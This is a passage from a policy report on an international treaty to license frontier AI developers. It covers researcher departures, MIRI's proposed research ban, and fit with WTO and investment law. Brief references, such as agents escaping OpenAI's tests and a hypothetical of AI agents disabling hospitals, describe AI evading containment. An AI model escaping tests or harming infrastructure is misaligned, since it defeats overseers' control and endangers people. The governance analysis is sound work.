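A treaty could use this idea for unpublished training methods but should drop the nationality test. Members would have promised one another to license their developers, so Canada would have little reason to stop Aster Labs from sharing a method with a Norwegian colleague. The risk arises when someone takes the method to an unlicensed developer or a state outside the treaty.

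In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred American citizens and residents, wherever they were, from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The rule depended on what people did and for whom, but it could still force an engineer to choose between keeping a job and keeping American citizenship or residency. A similar rule for AI researchers would be harder to enforce, because officials could watch a few dozen chip factories but two people can share a training method in a private conversation.

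Employers can slow the spread of methods by contract, but not everywhere. California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has voided them regardless of where the employee signed. Ontario banned most of them in 2021. Britain allows them if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some staff there not to work for up to a year. A treaty could require a similar pause, with full pay, for the few people who know a licensed developer's most dangerous methods. In six months, some of their knowledge would become outdated, and the burden on them would be bearable.

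A general non-compete rule would be a mistake. Many economists and lawyers credit California's ban on non-competes with much of Silicon Valley's success. Freedom to leave also has some value for safety, because staff who cannot leave have less power to make a careless developer change its ways. Anthropic exists because a group of OpenAI staff disagreed with their employer, partly over safety, and could start a competitor.

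### A limit on the research itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods, proposes regulating the research wherever it happens. In November 2025, Scher and his colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans all training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22.

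The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, decentralized training that could escape monitoring, chip manufacturing, and chip design. An international body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which it would monitor, and "banned" work. States could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Because the ban applies to the work, a researcher could not avoid it by leaving Aster Labs for a start-up or a university, or by working at home.

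Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They consider it necessary here because a limit on compute would become steadily less effective if methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year. After four years at that rate, about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^26 now. Single discoveries can also bring large gains without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

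To check compliance with the ban, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers with representatives of their home state present, track where former AI researchers now work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. MIRI's draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. This figure combines 2,708 names from six published lists of contributors to models such as GPT-5 and Llama 3 with an allowance for companies that publish no list. A few hundred of these people may be critical, but any of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences might have the next good idea.

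The draft would forbid ordinary academic work, including much of what the Marin and Covenant teams publish. In the United States it would also face a constitutional challenge. Scher and colleagues point to the "born secret" rule, under which American law has treated information on nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued The Progressive magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

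The draft also mentions a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center. Set up in 1994, it paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Paying AI researchers to stop would cost far more. In 2025 Sam Altman claimed that Meta was offering OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses.

A licensing treaty lets approved developers continue their work, so it doesn't need a general ban on research into better methods. A narrower ban might be worthwhile, for instance on publishing methods designed to hide training from inspectors. MIRI's argument would be much stronger if governments decided to halt frontier development altogether, because a halt in training would achieve little if research kept making small runs more powerful.

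### When AI does more of the research

Researchers' moves may matter less if AI systems take over more of their work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is uncertain, because people still supervised that work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the trend is roughly right, a growing share of the company's research ability is in its internal models and chips, which stay with the company when researchers leave. An entity-based licence would then control capability more effectively than it does now.

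But researchers who leave can use AI too. Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which agents improve its models and infrastructure. When it announced its funding, it claimed that its people are at least ten times as productive as those elsewhere, but it has published no data to support this. Even a much smaller gain would let 40 people do work that recently took a hundred. How much a researcher loses by leaving depends on how far the laboratory's internal models are ahead of those that anyone can rent. If the lead is only a few months, the researcher loses little.

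### Forty researchers leave Aster Labs

Suppose 40 of Aster Labs' 200 researchers resign at the end of 2026 and found a company called Dunlin. They take no weights, code or data, so the successor test doesn't apply, and they have no financial link with Aster. Aster spends $700 million a year on research, or $3.5 million per researcher. If Dunlin spends at the same rate, its first annual research budget is $140 million.

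The table assumes that Dunlin then grows fast, spends 60% of its budget on computing, and puts half of that into its largest run. It uses the earlier price of two dollars per chip-hour, at which 10^25 FLOP costs about 14 million dollars.

| Year | Research spending | Largest run | Triggers that Dunlin has reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $140 million | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 2028 | $350 million | 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
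| 2029 | $700 million | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, $500 million |
| 2030 | $1.2 billion | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | All of these, and $1 billion |

A spending trigger of 500 million dollars applies to Dunlin again in January 2029, two years after the founders left, if it counts planned spending, or in January 2030 if it counts only the previous year's spending. A compute trigger of 10^25 FLOP applies from the first large run. If Dunlin raised as much as Discovery Loop and spent it evenly over two years, it would reach the 500 million dollar trigger in 2027 but would never reach a 1 billion dollar trigger.

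The two-year gap is less alarming than it looks. With methods a year ahead of everyone else's, Dunlin's 2027 run might match what an outsider could do with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute. But open models had caught up with GPT-5 by early 2026, so Dunlin would be well behind the frontier. The gap would become dangerous if the founders had discovered a much more efficient method while at Aster and kept it to themselves.

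Regulators could narrow the gap with a lower trigger for companies founded by former employees of licensed developers. If more than a fifth of a firm's researchers had left licensed developers in the past two years, the firm would have to register once it planned to spend 100 million dollars a year. Dunlin would register in January 2027, and Thinking Machines would have had to do so in 2025. The rule would apply to the firm, so no researcher would need permission to join it. A firm close to the limit might still turn away an applicant from OpenAI to avoid the paperwork. That is a good reason to require only registration, basic security and incident reports until the firm reaches the ordinary trigger.

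None of this applies if Dunlin sets up in a state outside the treaty. Canada would know from Aster's departure notices that the researchers had left, and could hold them to any paid pause they had agreed to. Treaty members could refuse to sell Dunlin chips, but its 2027 run needs only about 21 million chip-hours. That is 2,400 chips running for a year, few enough to smuggle or rent through a shell company.

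## Fitting the licence to trade and investment law

Suppose Dunlin sets up in a country that hasn't joined the treaty and trains its model there. Treaty members could bar it from selling to their citizens, but that country's government might reply that they promised decades ago to keep their markets open to its companies. Most of those promises are in the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members and lets only governments bring cases. More than 2,000 investment treaties are also in force, and they usually let a foreign company sue a government directly for compensation.

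These agreements all allow a state to license AI developers, but they limit how differently it can treat companies from different countries and can make refusing a licence expensive.

### What states have promised on services

A company that answers customers' questions with a model over the internet is probably selling a service. If so, the relevant agreement is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), and four of its rules matter for a developer licence.

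| Rule | What it forbids | Licence provision that could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Most-favoured-nation treatment | Treating one country's services worse than another's | Accepting Norwegian licences but not Brazilian ones of equal quality |
| Market access | Caps on the number of suppliers, required forms of company, limits on foreign ownership | Licensing only five developers, or demanding a local subsidiary |
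| National treatment | Treating foreign suppliers worse than domestic ones | Stricter audits for foreign-owned developers |
| Domestic regulation | Arbitrary or needlessly burdensome licensing | Unpublished criteria, or no answer to an application |

The most-favoured-nation rule covers almost every service, but market access and national treatment apply only to the sectors a state has included in its list, subject to any limits it set there.

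A rule can breach national treatment without mentioning nationality. If the EU set its spending threshold at five billion dollars a year, it might cover several American developers and no European one. The United States could argue that the EU had chosen the number for that reason, and the EU would have to show that it had based the number on the danger. This would be easier if independent experts had publicly recommended the threshold.

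Trade law constrains licensing procedures less than it appears to, because states agreed in 1994 to negotiate detailed rules and the full WTO membership has never finished them. Until it does, a state must decide applications within a reasonable time in the service sectors where it has made commitments. Its licensing requirements should be objective, transparent and no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. That test is a poor fit for a licence meant to stop a model from escaping during a test. A group of 70 members has gone further and adopted common rules on good licensing practice, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation*.

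Governments have more freedom as customers. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the rules on market access, national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment do not apply to services that government agencies buy for their own use. A state could therefore begin by having its ministries buy only from licensed developers.

### Which service is a chatbot?

Most states based their lists on a 1991 United Nations classification, which has a heading for computer services, including data processing, and separate headings for legal, medical and educational services. A chatbot can sort a spreadsheet, draft a will and explain a diagnosis in one conversation. If a state had opened computer services but kept medicine closed, it would call the chatbot's advice about a diagnosis a medical service, while the developer's government would call it data processing.

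A state may also have promised more than it meant to. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from dispute panels, held that China's promise on distributing sound recordings included music sold online, because the wording was general enough to cover a new technology. Trager and colleagues rely on that case when they assume that WTO law covers AI, though they concede this is debatable.

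Governments have not settled which rules apply to a downloaded model. From 1998 they agreed not to charge customs duties on software downloads, streaming and similar transmissions, but that agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). By May, 60 WTO members had accepted a permanent ban on such duties among themselves. A member outside that group could now try to tax foreign models, but taxing only models from certain countries would still conflict with most-favoured-nation treatment.

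A developer that trains models only for its own use sells nothing, so the services rules would hardly apply to it. It would have to rely on an investment treaty.

### Products made with unlicensed AI

Trager and colleagues propose a ban on importing goods made with AI from uncertified states. The ban would fall under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which generally prohibits import bans and requires equal treatment for "like" products. A gearbox that an engineer designed with an unlicensed model is physically the same as one designed without it, so the ban would probably breach GATT unless an exception applied.

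The closest precedent is a WTO dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a state could sometimes restrict imports because of how foreigners produced them, but it ruled against the ban, partly because the ban kept out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. The United States then accepted foreign programmes of comparable effect and let exporters from uncertified countries show that they had used the right nets. The Appellate Body approved the revised rules in 2001.

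A plan that certifies whole countries has the same defect as the original shrimp ban, because it shuts out careful developers in uncertified states. Members could avoid this by letting those developers qualify individually.

A WTO panel may soon rule on trade measures based on how goods are produced. The EU charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and some other goods, and on 25 September 2026 the WTO set up a panel to hear Russia's complaint about the charge, according to TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026). Eighteen other members, including China, the United States, Japan and Britain, reserved the right to take part. A win for the EU would only partly support the case for an AI import ban, because carbon is easier to measure than a particular model's involvement in a design.

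A separate WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade favours national rules based on international standards. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international AI organization could write those standards. For the standards to count as international, the organization would have to be open to every WTO member. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe labels on tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international because countries could join the body that set it only by invitation. Standards set by a small group of friendly states could be rejected for the same reason.

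Members that refused to sell chips to outsiders would need an excuse too, because the GATT restricts export bans as well as import bans.

### Public order and the gambling case

Under the GATS, a state may adopt a measure that breaks its commitments if the measure is necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. The state must face a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. It also may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries or disguises a restriction on trade. States often fail this last condition, which is in the opening words of the exception.

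The best guide is a dispute over online betting. Antigua and Barbuda licensed websites that took bets from Americans. The United States prosecuted foreign operators under three federal laws, and Antigua complained to the WTO in 2003. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005.

1. It asked whether the United States had opened this sector. The American list included "other recreational services (except sporting)". The United States denied that it had meant gambling, but the Appellate Body held that the entry covered it.
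2. It asked whether the ban limited market access. As Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, explain, the ban looked like an internal regulation but had the same effect as a quota of zero, so it breached the rule.
3. It asked whether the ban was necessary, and accepted that it was. The panel had faulted the United States for not consulting Antigua first, but the Appellate Body held that talks with an uncertain result were not an alternative to a ban.
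4. It asked whether the United States had applied the ban even-handedly. A law on horse racing appeared to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets on certain races. For that reason the defence failed, as ASIL reported.

Many lawyers dislike the second step, which treats a ban as a quota of zero. *A Gambling Paradox* argues that a ban which treats all origins alike is not a quota. If the Appellate Body was right, a ban on selling unlicensed models could also be a quota of zero, and the state would need an exception even if its law treated everyone equally. A licence that any qualified developer can get is less like a quota, because nothing limits how many developers may qualify.

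Antigua gained very little from winning. In 2007 a panel found that the United States had still not complied, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* reports that Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year and that the United States began negotiating to withdraw its promise on gambling. The arbitrator allowed $21 million a year, which Antigua could collect by suspending American intellectual property rights (IP-Watch, *Bark but no bite*, 2014). The Jamaica Observer (2025) quoted an Antiguan estimate of $315 million in losses by 2018, which equals 15 years at the arbitrator's rate. The dispute was still open in January 2025.

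A small state that objected to a large state's AI ban could expect similar treatment. The case also shows treaty drafters the risk of exemptions. If a licensing law excused a domestic military contractor or a national laboratory that sold its model commercially, that exemption could defeat the state's defence, much as the horse-racing law did.

### Protecting human life

The GATS and the GATT also excuse measures necessary to protect human life or health. This exception fits a licence meant to prevent catastrophes better than the public order exception does, and the GATT has no public order exception. The same condition about arbitrary discrimination applies.

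Panels judge necessity by weighing the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI controls to pass this test if they are effective and follow agreed international standards. Preventing mass deaths is clearly an important goal, but effectiveness is harder to show and varies greatly between the possible bans.

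Banning access to an unlicensed model takes away much of the developer's income and keeps the model from local users. Also banning gearboxes designed with that model would add little safety, and customs officers could not tell which gearboxes those were. A panel would probably tell the state to ban the model but not the gearboxes.

States do not have to prove the danger beyond dispute. When France banned asbestos, Canada, a large exporter, argued that controlled use would be enough. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the ban, ruling that France could choose its own level of protection and that a government may rely in good faith on respected scientific opinion outside the majority. Asbestos had already killed many thousands of people, however, whereas a state that banned an AI model would be relying on tests that specialists consider immature. It would need records from those tests, not just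 a general fear of AI.

### The security exception

Governments that restrict technology usually prefer to invoke national security. Article XXI of the GATT lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to fissionable materials, if it relates to arms and supplies for the military, or if the state takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The GATS has a nearly identical list (both texts are in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025).

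A panel first interpreted this article in 2019. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory after 2014 and claimed that only Russia could judge its own security needs. The United States, which was not a party, also argued that the panel could not review the matter. The panel disagreed and applied a three-part test.

1. A panel decides for itself whether an emergency existed. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough.
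2. The state chooses its essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more fully it must explain them.
3. The measure must be a plausible way of protecting those interests. Beyond that, the state alone decides whether it is necessary.

Russia's security defence succeeded because the UN General Assembly had recognized an armed conflict with Ukraine. In 2020 a panel accepted Saudi Arabia's refusal to let a Qatari broadcaster use its courts during a diplomatic crisis, but not its failure to prosecute a pirate television service, because that failure had no plausible link to security. According to Third World Network, panels in 2022 rejected the American defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because the United States had not imposed them in time of war or another emergency.

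A developer licence imposed in an ordinary year would probably fail the first part of this test, because the risk that a model might one day help someone make a pathogen is not an emergency in international relations. A state would have a better case if a foreign developer's AI agents had just disabled its hospitals and the developer's government refused to act. Nuclear regulators don't face this difficulty because the article, written in 1947, names fissionable materials and requires no emergency for them, but it doesn't mention model weights.

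Article XXI also protects action a state takes to carry out its UN Charter obligations on peace and security. A binding Security Council resolution on unlicensed AI would therefore give members a strong defence, but any permanent member could veto it.

In March 2026 the United States proposed that WTO members interpret the security exceptions so that a panel would only note that a state had invoked them, according to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). A 2024 version from the Biden administration had emphasized that the injured state could still seek compensation for lost trade without proving a breach, but the new proposal does not mention this remedy. Under either version, Canada could invoke security to exclude an unlicensed American model without a panel's approval, and the United States could do the same to a Canadian model for purely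 commercial reasons.

### Appeals into the void

A state that loses before a WTO panel can often avoid the result by appealing, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, when a United States block on new appointments left it without enough members. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, asked for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that members never accepted. Sumana and Van den Bossche, in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (2025), expect the Appellate Body to stay inoperative for years.

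A state that loses a WTO dispute can still appeal, but nobody hears the appeal and the panel's ruling never becomes binding. According to Mail & Guardian, there have been 25 of these appeals "into the void". Members nevertheless keep using the system, with 55 new cases by October, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

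Some WTO members, including China, Brazil and the EU, have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators and accept the result. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that the MPIA has 61 members and has resolved two appeals. The United States has not joined.

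The effect of a WTO dispute on a licensing regime depends on which country complains. If China challenged an EU ban on an unlicensed Chinese model, the outcome of an appeal would bind both. If the United States challenged the same ban, the EU could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, though the EU has criticized others for doing so.

The United States would then be unlikely to wait for a WTO panel. In 2026 it imposed extra duties of 25% on most Brazilian goods, and a further 12.5% on many, after investigations under its own trade law. Brazil asked for a panel at the November meeting, and the United States blocked its first request. A government that refused a licence to an American developer would have more reason to fear a tariff like this than a WTO ruling.

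### What investors can claim

Investment treaties protect people and companies that own businesses in another state. Two protections matter most for licences. The state must pay if it expropriates an investment, including through measures that leave the owner with the shares but destroy their value. It must also give investors "fair and equitable treatment", which tribunals have generally read as a bar on arbitrary decisions, unfair procedures and broken official assurances. Arbitrators decide disputes under these treaties, and they usually award money rather than order the state to restore a permit.

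| Case | What the state did | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tecmed v. Mexico (2003) | Refused to renew a landfill's permit | About $52 million | Mexico paid $5.5 million plus interest |
| Philip Morris v. Uruguay (2016) | Tightened rules on cigarette packs | About $22 million | Claim failed, and the company paid $7 million towards Uruguay's costs |
| Vattenfall v. Germany (settled 2021) | Closed nuclear plants early | About €4.7 billion | Vattenfall received about €1.4 billion |

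Tecmed, a Spanish company, bought a hazardous waste site near Hermosillo in northern Mexico. In 1998 the environmental agency refused to renew the site's one-year permit, citing breaches such as accepting too much waste. The tribunal found that the breaches were minor and had not endangered health, and that the agency was responding mainly to local protests. It weighed the harm to the owner against the public benefit and held that Mexico had expropriated the site. A regulator may therefore have less freedom than it expects to refuse renewal of an annual licence. If Canada refused to renew Aster Labs' licence over a late audit report during a wave of public anger at AI, it could lose on the same reasoning.

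Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's rules limiting each cigarette brand to a single variant and requiring health warnings to cover 80% of the pack. The tribunal held that a state does not expropriate a business by regulating to protect health if the regulation is in good faith, non-discriminatory and proportionate. It also gave weight to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, so Uruguay did not have to prove the science alone. An AI treaty could give similar support to a small state that licenses AI developers. One arbitrator dissented on the single-variant rule, which he thought Uruguay had adopted with hardly any study.

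Germany decided to close its reactors after Fukushima, only months after it had extended their working lives. Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, had done nothing wrong. Germany's constitutional court largely upheld the phase-out but required compensation for some of the losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four power companies about 2.4 billion euros. Vattenfall dropped its arbitration claim as part of the deal, so the arbitrators never decided whether the phase-out broke the Energy Charter Treaty. A government that halted all frontier training after an accident in another country would be in a similar position, since it would be stopping careful developers as well as careless ones.

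Refusing a licence outright carries the least legal risk when the applicant is new. A company that has spent money only on its application usually has little that a state could expropriate, though some treaties also protect investors who are trying to enter. The risk is greater in the first year of a licensing regime, when the regulator may refuse companies that have operated lawfully for a decade. A transition period and provisional licences would reduce this risk.

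### Canada revokes one licence and spares another

Suppose Aster Holdings is a Singapore company and its laboratory, Aster Labs, works in Canada. Aster Labs has broken its promise to keep its test machines offline, as in the earlier example. Eider, a Canadian-owned rival, did exactly the same. Canada revokes Aster's licence and fines Eider one million dollars.

Singapore could complain to the WTO. If Canada has opened computer services to foreign companies, Singapore would argue that Canada had treated a foreign supplier worse than a like domestic one. Canada would reply that the revocation was necessary to protect life. Canada would probably pass the necessity test, since agents escaped from OpenAI's tests in July, but it would have trouble showing that it had applied the rule even-handedly.

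Canada's best argument comes from the gambling case. Antigua had pointed to American betting companies that the authorities had failed to prosecute, and the Appellate Body held that a few isolated examples did not prove discrimination. That reasoning is more convincing for a country with thousands of betting businesses than for a regulator with two licensees, since Eider is half of the Canadian record.

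If Singapore won, Canada would have to end the discrimination, either by restoring Aster's licence or by revoking Eider's too. Revoking Eider's licence would comply with WTO rules but would not help Aster. Both countries belong to the MPIA, so Canada could not block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear appeals.

Aster Holdings might prefer to sue Canada itself under the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement that both countries belong to. The CPTPP protects states from most expropriation claims over public welfare measures, but only if the measures do not discriminate. Suppose Aster Labs was worth four billion dollars before the revocation and its chips and contracts are worth one billion afterwards. If the tribunal awarded the difference, Canada would owe three billion dollars, enough to fund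 a regulator with a budget of 200 million a year for 15 years.

Canada could invoke the CPTPP's security exception, which lets a state act as it considers necessary and, unlike the GATT's, does not require an emergency. This defence might succeed, but Canada would have to explain why Aster's breach threatened national security and Eider's identical breach did not.

The result would change if Aster had also deleted its network logs and lied to inspectors. The two companies would then no longer be in like circumstances, and deliberate false statements would be a published ground for revocation. Canada would need to have recorded these reasons at the time, because few tribunals accept reasons that a regulator produces after a lawsuit begins.

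Eider's owners could not have used the CPTPP against Canada if the roles had been reversed. This gives regulators a reason to be gentler with foreign companies and domestic owners a reason to hold their shares through a foreign company. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company shortly before it sued Australia over plain cigarette packs. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse because Philip Morris had reorganized when the dispute was foreseeable. A developer that reorganized years before a dispute would be much harder to stop.

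### A clause on conflicts between treaties

Drafters can settle many of these conflicts in advance. When the same states belong to two treaties on the same subject, the later one generally prevails between them, but lawyers can argue for years over whether two treaties share a subject. An explicit clause would be clearer, such as "Between members, this agreement prevails over earlier trade and investment agreements, provided that the member applied the same criteria to domestic and foreign developers." The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1992 had a similar clause giving priority to several named environmental treaties.

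Vague wording about how a licensing agreement relates to trade law is worse than none. The preamble to the 2000 Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms says that the protocol does not change existing rights and also that it is not subordinate to other agreements. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving modified crops, the EU relied partly on the protocol. In 2006 the WTO panel declined to take it into account because some WTO members had not joined it.

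As that ruling shows, a conflict clause cannot reduce the rights of a state outside the treaty. Treaty members could ask the WTO to waive their trade obligations to such states. Since 2003 a waiver has let countries limit their rough diamond trade to participants in the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop rebel armies from selling diamonds. That waiver needed broad support, and the United States would be unlikely to accept one for AI at present.

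The treaty could send investors' disputes over licensing decisions to the licensing state's courts instead of arbitration. The CPTPP sets a precedent by letting a member deny arbitration to companies that challenge its tobacco rules. Investors from states outside the AI treaty would keep their arbitration rights under older agreements until members renegotiated those agreements one by one.

### Equal treatment, reasons and recognition

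The easiest protection is a regulator that treats like cases alike and can prove it. The treaty should require members to apply the same triggers, conditions and penalties to domestic and foreign developers, and to publish a table of past penalties that a company can compare with its own. With such a table, Canada would have seen the risk before it sent the letter to Aster. Bars on foreign control, like the one for American reactors, would openly break the equal-treatment rule, which is another reason to leave them out.

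Written reasons and a prompt appeal, which the licence needs for other purposes, also address most complaints about unfair treatment. In Tecmed's case, the agency never clearly warned the company that it could lose its permit over its breaches, or gave it a chance to correct them.

Members should also accept one another's licences, so that a developer with a Canadian licence can sell in Germany without a second examination. The GATS allows a state to recognize some countries' licences and not others, but the state must give the remaining countries a chance to negotiate the same recognition or to show that their licences are as good. A treaty that any state can join on equal terms meets this requirement better than an agreement between Canada and Germany alone.

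### Trade with non-members

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has the most successful rules on trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later stopped exporting to them. They also banned imports of some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Diplomats often credit these rules with persuading South Korea and others to join. No government challenged the rules under the GATT, and every UN member has now joined the protocol.

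The protocol also called for members to consider a ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that a factory had cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A ban on goods designed with an unlicensed AI model would be even harder to apply, because a model's advice leaves none of the traces that a solvent might.

An AI treaty could copy the same boundaries:

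| Trade with a non-member | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Access to an unlicensed frontier model | Ban |
| Products with such a model built in | Ban, from a published list |
| Products that someone designed with its help | No restriction |
| Large quantities of advanced chips, or computing time | Ban, unless the buyer has a licence |

The most useful clause to copy is the protocol's exemption, which let members trade with a non-member if a meeting of the members found that the non-member fully complied with the controls and had submitted data to prove it. Such a clause makes it easier to argue that the ban targets conduct rather than countries, a point on which the first American shrimp rule was weak.

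The comparison with ozone is seriously flawed because the United States and Europe made most of the chemicals and belonged to the Montreal Protocol from the beginning, so its trade restrictions hurt outsiders more than members. An AI treaty that began without the United States and banned American models would cut its own members off from most of the leading systems and probably bring tariffs. To avoid this, members would have to let individual American developers qualify by accepting a member's inspectors and conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit outside evaluators, so some might agree. The US government could still keep foreign inspectors out with an order like the one it gave Anthropic in June.
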